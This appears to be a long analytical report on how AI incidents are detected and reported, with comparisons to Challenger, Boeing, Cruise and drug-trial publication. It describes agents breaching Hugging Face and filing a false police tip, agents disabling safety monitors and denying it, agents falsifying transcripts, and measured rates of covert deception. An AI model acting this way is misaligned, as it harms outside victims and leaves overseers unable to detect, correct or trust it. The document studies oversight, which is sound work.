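Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made its enquiry as a customer four days after the attack by its own agents had ended.

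The July 19 alert concerned agents that were by then taking over more of OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the earlier attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore traced the attack to its agents by investigating different misbehaviour and comparing findings with Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, they would not have triggered the alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its role in the attack much later or not at all.

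All three alerts came from tools that watch a computer network for intrusions and failures. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, which seem better suited to noticing hundreds of agents discussing an attack. But it used them mainly on agents doing its internal coding, and this was a research run. A better monitor would not necessarily have helped in June, because staff understood much of what caused that alert and let the test continue.

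OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents reasoned so openly. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring system after studying this incident, so catching it would be only weak evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

### Incidents that sat unread

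Anthropic began searching its old transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Occasional human checks would very probably have missed them all. If three records in 141,000 show a break-in, someone who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2% chance of finding one.

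Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model reached a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a tip about one of them, falsely claiming to recall seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of the listed rules might therefore have missed the tip.

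Anthropic and the police both had a record of the tip, but at first neither knew what it was. The police site had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own records on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. The police then found it in the site's records, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The public therefore has better evidence for the tip than for the count of visa applications, because the police confirmed the tip from a record that Anthropic did not control.

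The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so reporting it immediately would have shortened the delay by only about a ninth.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-ins by Claude models | April | Late July | About three months |
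| First visa application | May | Late September | About four months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | Nine days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim had noticed the attack and published what it knew. Four cases are too few to prove much, and a list like this makes detection look faster than it is because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

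Running monitors over old transcripts can recover some of what live monitoring missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of recent internal tests for cases where a model had got out of its test environment. The company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its own test software to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none of these had compromised an outside system. Anthropic also built a tool that blocks attempted escapes as they happen and alerts a person.

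### Poor work and missing monitors

A monitor that looks for forbidden actions has little to find when a model does worse work than it could. For example, a model might complete 30% of difficult coding tasks when it tries, but only 20% of equally hard tasks of one kind because it quietly holds back on them.

A failed coding task looks much the same whether the model tried or not, so the evidence is the difference between its failure rates on two kinds of task. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 290 tasks of each kind, assuming the tasks are independent. Few people who use a model for research would run that comparison, and without it they would probably conclude that their idea had failed. If the model refused openly, they would at least know why they had no result.

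Monitoring also fails when the agents being monitored disable it. OpenAI disclosed two cases from October 2026, both during ordinary engineering work. On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was building test tasks for a researcher, who had told it not to post anything in the company's chat service while searching there. The agent used this instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, not that it had suppressed the alerts.

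Three days later, an agent running on another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, removed a monitor from some software while changing the software to match another version. It told the user the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity level, the only one that immediately pages its security team, and no automatic system stopped either run. In several other cases, agents launched new software with monitoring turned off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI's monitors still covered those agents but not the software they had launched. The company has since told the AI model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring.

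OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. It plans to test this by running paired tasks and examining the models' internal activity. The answer is important for predicting what such models will do next, but an overseer would have lost the same information either way.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

An agent's own report is often the first account anyone reads of what it did, and the easiest to obtain. During the July incident, the agents could have told people what was happening. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Their reasoning suggested that they thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

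The October denial was a single case, but researchers had measured similar behaviour earlier. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, built with the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, that counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of tests and o4-mini in 8.7%. The researchers then trained versions of both models to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

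That is about a thirtyfold reduction, but some serious failures remained. The models may also have behaved better because they had become better at recognising tests. The researchers designed the tests to bring out this behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often an ordinary report leaves something out. The models are now old, and the cases of October 2026 show that newer ones can still give misleading accounts of their work.

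Models can also corrupt the material that other people summarise. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Mislabelling is especially serious when investigators use AI models to sort transcripts, because people may never open one labelled harmless.

### METR's analysis agents

METR faced this problem. For most of its work, it relied on analysis agents, which are AI models that an investigator uses to read and summarise records of other AI systems. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

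METR ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts. In each search, an AI model went through every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that best fitted a description such as deceiving humans, and rated each from one to five for importance. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, investigated some of the transcripts further, and wrote up its conclusions. METR's staff read these write-ups and checked what they could. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for at least three of the 12 searches the staff did not have time to read and use much of the output.

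Some of the analysis agents' errors were simple. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and METR did not realise this for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up. A search for cases of agents alerting humans returned ten entries, at least four of which were false alarms.

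METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent in the incident used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, the second agent replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

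This bias is more troubling than random mistakes because it does not average out over many summaries. METR worried that it had received too charitable a picture of the agents' reasoning and deception, and perhaps an exaggerated one of how impressive and well coordinated they were. Its figure for the number of messages is more reliable than some of its other findings, because it comes from a fairly mechanical count using a copy of the board. The finding that agents only rarely tried to avoid detection by humans rests largely on an analysis agent's judgement about deception, where METR had most reason to expect excessive charity. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion, but it developed all the models involved, including the one METR used.

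GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, and its agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew was out of bounds. METR noticed no specific case of an analysis agent lying but was not confident that it would have detected one. It also suggested that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might make a model more likely to collude with them.

People make mistakes in summaries too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists "modifying transcripts outlining their previous activities" among the ways agents worked to conceal cheating. A reader could easily take this to mean agents had rewritten the record of their past actions, but METR found only failed attempts to do so. Still, METR thought a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors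 its analysis agents made.

However, nobody had enough time to read all the transcripts. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and they wrote that a similar investigation without AI help would have been "completely infeasible". Rough arithmetic supports this. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI models process. A million tokens of English is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators instead used AI, with about $400,000 worth of computing at list prices, and learned a great deal that nobody outside OpenAI had known, including that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

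The realistic alternative to a flawed AI summary was therefore a very small sample read by people, which would also have had large gaps. The two methods can be combined, but it matters how people choose what to read. If they check only the passages an AI model has picked out, they can catch its false alarms and misreadings but will not see what it missed. Reading transcripts chosen at random can reveal those omissions, at least if they are common. METR's staff read some random passages, but an analysis agent had selected most of the transcript text they read.

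## What staff pass upward and what they can tell outsiders

After someone notices an incident, an employee has to tell a manager, and each manager above has to pass it on. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, Tullock (1965) argues that layers of management distort information for two reasons. Nobody at the top can absorb everything that people below know, so each layer has to condense what it passes on. Subordinates also depend on their superiors for promotion, so they learn to report what their superiors like to hear. In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) also expects officials to exaggerate whatever makes them look good and play down whatever doesn't.

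These losses multiply, as they do at the other stages of reporting. If six layers each lose 10% of what they receive, 53% of the original gets through. If each loses half, 1.6% does.

The same arithmetic applies when managers tone down a message. Suppose an engineer rates a fault's severity at 80 out of 100, and six managers in turn lower the rating by 10%. The executive at the top sees a rating of 42.5. If she acts only on ratings above 50, she does nothing, though no manager took off more than eight points. She could correct for this by dividing every rating by 0.53, but she would then treat a rating of 42 that no one had lowered as a 79.

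Downs discussed several remedies, including using duplicate channels, correcting for known biases, and bypassing the middle layers to talk to the people at the bottom. An outside investigator who talks to a developer's engineers is doing the last of these.

### Reluctance to give bad news

People hold back bad news even when their careers don't depend on it. *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (Rosen and Tesser, 1970) describes an experiment in which students had to tell another participant to phone home about very good or very bad news. The students were more likely to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum" about undesirable messages.

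In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News*, Bond and Anderson (1987) had people give someone else their result on an intelligence test. The messengers hesitated longer before reporting a failure, but only when the recipient could see them. This suggests that part of the reluctance comes from concern about how the messenger appears to others, which is an argument for anonymous reporting.

The worry about looking bad has some basis. In 11 experiments, John, Blunden and Liu (*Shooting the Messenger*, 2019) found that people tend to dislike whoever brings bad news, even when the messenger plainly had no part in causing it.

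Workplace studies also find a good deal of silence. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The sample is small, and the figure includes anyone who recalled even one such occasion. Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008), in *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues*, surveyed 606 nurses in 30 workgroups at an American hospital. Nurses who identified with their group kept quiet less often, especially where the group thought managers made decisions fairly. A survey like this cannot show whether the fairness or the candour came first.

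Staff may stay silent more because they expect nothing to change than because they fear punishment. Detert and Burris (2016), in *Can Your Employees Really Speak Freely?*, reported that people cited futility 1.8 times as often as fear when explaining why they had not taken ideas to their boss. If so, a company that never punishes anyone for speaking up could still hear very little from its staff.

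### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

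The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, bypassed the hierarchy and questioned engineers directly. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

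His figures for the main engines show that the gap arose between one layer and the next. Marshall's engineers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, while the NASA managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. Engineers also disagreed with each other. Those at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the chance at 1 in 10,000.

The shuttle's later record gives a rough check on the overall estimates. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or one in 68. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%, compared with about one in a million under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so the flights were not identical trials, but no plausible adjustment would make management's estimate credible.

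*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) argues that engineers and managers both saw O-ring damage on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it as normal, so for years staff reported upward, in good faith, that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan disputes the account in which honest engineers warned managers who would not listen. Protecting dissenters would do little about a danger that the people closest to it no longer consider unusual.

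### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the certification of new aircraft to the manufacturers' employees. Boeing paid these authorized representatives while they acted for the FAA.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In its final report of September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a test result that Boeing knew about and the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four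 authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

In 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. The wording was arguably defensible, but it discouraged the regulator from asking questions.

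In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that information also got lost inside the FAA. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful in 2016 and did not submit certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

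When Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Their employer ran the survey, so the true figures may have been higher. The survey doesn't show that the four who knew about the simulator test kept quiet out of fear. They may have assumed that someone else would tell the FAA, or that later changes had dealt with the problem.

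In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who these representatives are and barred their managers from interfering with their work for the agency.

### A warning that reached the top

Staff can warn top executives without outsiders hearing of it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report. The employees said no extra security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

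"Overruled" would be closer than "ignored", since the executives evidently read the emails and answered them. It is also unclear whether the monitoring the two wanted would have stopped the attack.

In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas had written to OpenAI asking about the incident. The Office of Rep. Casar notes in a follow-up letter that OpenAI's response pointed to a conference talk, a blog post and METR's investigation, all already public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports from a later letter by Casar and 19 other House Democrats that the response did not mention the two employees' warnings. The lawmakers cited the Times as their source for the warnings. Although Congress had asked OpenAI directly, it learned of the warnings only because employees talked to the newspaper and let it see the emails.

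### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

The best data on what staff reveal comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

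Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In the 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations*, which covers 1,921 cases, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, about three times as many as internal audit did. Employees supplied 52% of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly 22% of all the cases. Both studies include only discovered frauds, so neither measures the share of all fraud that employees expose.

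The figures may also overstate how well insiders can act as a check on AI. A researcher who thinks a model is becoming harder to monitor may have no broken law to point to, whereas an accountant who finds false invoices knows they are illegal and can copy them.

### What the law protects

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) identifies this as the main gap in ordinary whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. Newer laws and one bill in Congress partly address it.

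| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
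| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |

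SB 53 does not require that anyone has broken a law, but the risk must be "catastrophic", meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would fall far short of that. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of people the law covers. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem may therefore have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Large developers must also give covered staff an anonymous way to report internally, update them monthly on their reports, and brief directors every quarter. These rules should help some warnings get past middle management to the directors, but not to anyone outside the company.

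The European rules cover more people, and the EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But reports have to concern a breach of the law, and it is doubtful how much the directive helps someone who works in San Francisco. The American bill would cover a failure to respond to a danger even if no law had been broken. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes an attempt by the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, to fast-track it in late September. The bill was still pending in November.

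Neither SB 53 nor the ordinary European reporting routes include a private evaluator such as METR. An employee who tells METR something the employer considers secret relies on the company's permission, the limits of which can be unclear.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that incident and was promoting an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

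Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On September 1, the news site The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face records. OpenAI fired the three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

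The two sides disagree about most of what matters.

| Subject | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak it was the way he communicated with METR, and told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups. Korbak believes that the real reason was his safety concerns. | They repeatedly broke clear policies on sensitive information. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. |
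| The leak | They were not the source and never gave outsiders confidential information. | It suspected them, but has published no evidence that they were the source. |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice. | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason. |
| An executive's email | OpenAI gave this as Wang's offence. She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. | It had no problem with the access itself. |
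| Explanation given | Nobody put the reasons in writing. | It found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes, and generally keeps employment matters private. |

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the METR investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. They say Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In a reply reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. This implies that it considers this conduct something worse, but it gives no example.

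OpenAI's accounts of METR's place in the dismissals are hard to reconcile. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the mishandling of information went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" suggests that this work was at least part of the alleged mishandling. METR declined to comment.

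OpenAI fired three of its safety staff. One had been an outside investigator's main technical contact, and some of the three had used disappearing messages with a person working on that investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen evidence that settles whether they broke a clear rule, or whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. They could have broken a real rule that OpenAI enforces selectively. The best evidence on whether it does would be how OpenAI has dealt with other staff who used Signal for work. The disappearing messages are presumably gone, along with anything in them that would have cleared the researchers.

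OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets. Even Anthropic, which has told its staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators, excludes some categories, such as the design of its models. But with a written rule of that kind, employees know in advance what they may say, and the three researchers asked OpenAI for one.

### What fear does to the channel

Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other staff from speaking, because colleagues cannot see the evidence either. Korbak says he has heard from former colleagues who are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and there is no survey to check it against. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety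 researchers over Signal chats*.

Suppose 50 employees know about a problem and each has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will tell. If a visible dismissal halves each person's chance, that falls to about 39%. If only three people know, the chance that at least one will tell is 6% even without a dismissal. Insiders are therefore a better check on widely known problems than on secrets held by a small team. Assuming independence also makes these estimates optimistic, because one dismissal can frighten all 50 people at once.

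Restrictive contracts can have the same effect as fear. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and voided such terms. Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that its agreements could penalise staff for going to regulators, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI replied that its policy protects the right to report to any government agency. Federal law protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but not those who disclose them to a journalist or an evaluator.

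Overseers have reason to be cautious about what insiders tell them. Employees usually see one team's work and may not know that another team has already fixed a problem they report. The people who come forward are likely to be more alarmed than their colleagues, and some have a grievance or hope for a reward. Korbak and Balesni had spent months arguing for limits on how OpenAI designs its models, so they had a cause to advance as well as jobs to defend. None of this makes an insider's account false, and the company is an interested party too.

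Documents help an overseer assess an insider's account whatever the insider's motive. The report about the two ignored warnings is stronger than most insider accounts because reporters saw the emails. An overseer with legal powers can go further and demand the whole exchange. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can ask a court to make the company hand over its internal messages. With a tip from an employee, they would know which ones to ask for.

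## What companies choose to disclose

Executives who know about an incident still decide how much to tell outsiders. They can omit a fact, report it late, or limit a report's scope to exclude awkward matters. They can also describe a bad result favourably, or run many tests and publish only the best result. An overseer can rarely measure how much a company held back, because that requires a full list of what the company could have disclosed.

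### Antidepressant trials

The clearest measurement comes from medicine, where a regulator had such a list. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the records of trials of 12 antidepressants held by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves new drugs, with the record of the same trials in the medical journals that doctors read.

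| FDA's verdict | Trials | Journals agreed with the FDA | Journals presented the result as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive.

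Omission and favourable framing contributed about equally to that gap. If the journals had left out the same 23 trials but described the rest as the FDA did, 37 of the remaining 51 (73%) would have looked positive. Omission therefore raised the apparent share of positive trials from 51% to 73%, and framing raised it to 94%.

Before a trial starts, the company has to tell the FDA which result will count as the main one. In each of the 11 reframed trials, the drug failed on that measure, and the article presented a different, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine of the articles left out the original main result altogether. Switching outcomes makes it easy to find a positive result, because if a trial of a useless drug measures 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference by luck.

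The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the benefit looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

The FDA's list revealed the gap because companies had to add trials to it before anyone knew the results. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, state its methods in advance, and later hand over the raw data, which the FDA's own statisticians analyse. Someone who read only the journals would find 51 articles and no sign of the other 23 trials. Statistical tests for selective reporting exist, but Turner and colleagues note that none can reliably detect it or rule it out.

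The FDA had the full results, but doctors did not. For eight of the 12 drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The comparison also can't show who was responsible, since companies may have failed to submit articles or journals may have rejected them.

Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefit by half as much. In the meantime, new rules had required companies to register trials publicly and report their results. The newer drugs had only 15 negative trials, so the comparison is suggestive at best, and it cannot show that the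 rules caused the change.

None of the AI reporting rules in force requires a developer to list its tests before running them. Mother Jones cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, mostly without publishing the results. OpenAI had described six cases of concerning behaviour in an announcement on September 16, 2026. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because many of the incidents may be trivial and nobody outside the companies knows how they counted them. The FDA's files let Turner and colleagues calculate such a rate for drug trials.

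### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over instead of staying still, dragging her about 20 feet.

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor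 Vehicles, but did not mention the dragging aloud in any of those meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions. Internet trouble probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and Cruise's staff did not describe what the officials had missed.

The first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the instructions asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. His draft needed approval from the deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging with a colleague before the NHTSA meeting. Staff softened "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding that the car then dragged her.

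A second report was due ten days after the crash. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, in particular on the pedestrian. One said there weren't, meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took him to mean that there were no updates of any kind and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise's policy did not require a lawyer to check a report that contained no updates, and there is no sign that one checked this report. The third report was the first to mention the dragging, after General Motors pressed for it.

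Some of the evidence looks less innocent than the confusion over the second report. Journalists saw a video that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Cruise issued its first press statement before it knew about the dragging, which is excusable, but it did not correct the statement afterwards. Employees also reported second-hand that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" because the Department of Motor Vehicles hadn't noticed.

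Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It did not interview the regulators. A forensic review could not determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen.

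Cruise later admitted to a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The admission is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of the law firm, which was working for Cruise and General Motors and had heard only from Cruise's side. But a company may admit to a charge because settling is safer than a trial. The admission also concerned the written report, while Cruise presented the firm's finding on intent as mainly about the oral briefings.

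Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and also paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Claims Journal (2024) reports that it agreed to pay the utilities commission another $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. The three payments total about $2.1 million. Losing its permit to run driverless cars in California was probably much worse for the company, which paused its driving nationwide.

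NHTSA says it discovered the omission by viewing video it had requested from Cruise. The agency had the video within hours of the first briefing, before the second written report arrived. If it had relied on the written reports alone, it would not have learned of the omission until November 3. The video also came from Cruise, but a recording of the whole event doesn't depend on a paralegal knowing what to include.

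### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into scores. Developers can test unreleased versions of a model there under false names.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled Chatbot Arena's contests from January to March 2025 and traced the anonymous models to their makers. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions in roughly the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. The developers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they discarded.

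Picking the best score biases it upwards even when all the versions are equally good. Every score includes some luck, measured by its standard error, s. If a developer enters N identical copies of a model, the best score will on average exceed the true one by

s × m(N)

where m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.6 for two copies, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of ten points, the best of 27 identical copies would typically score about 20 points too high.

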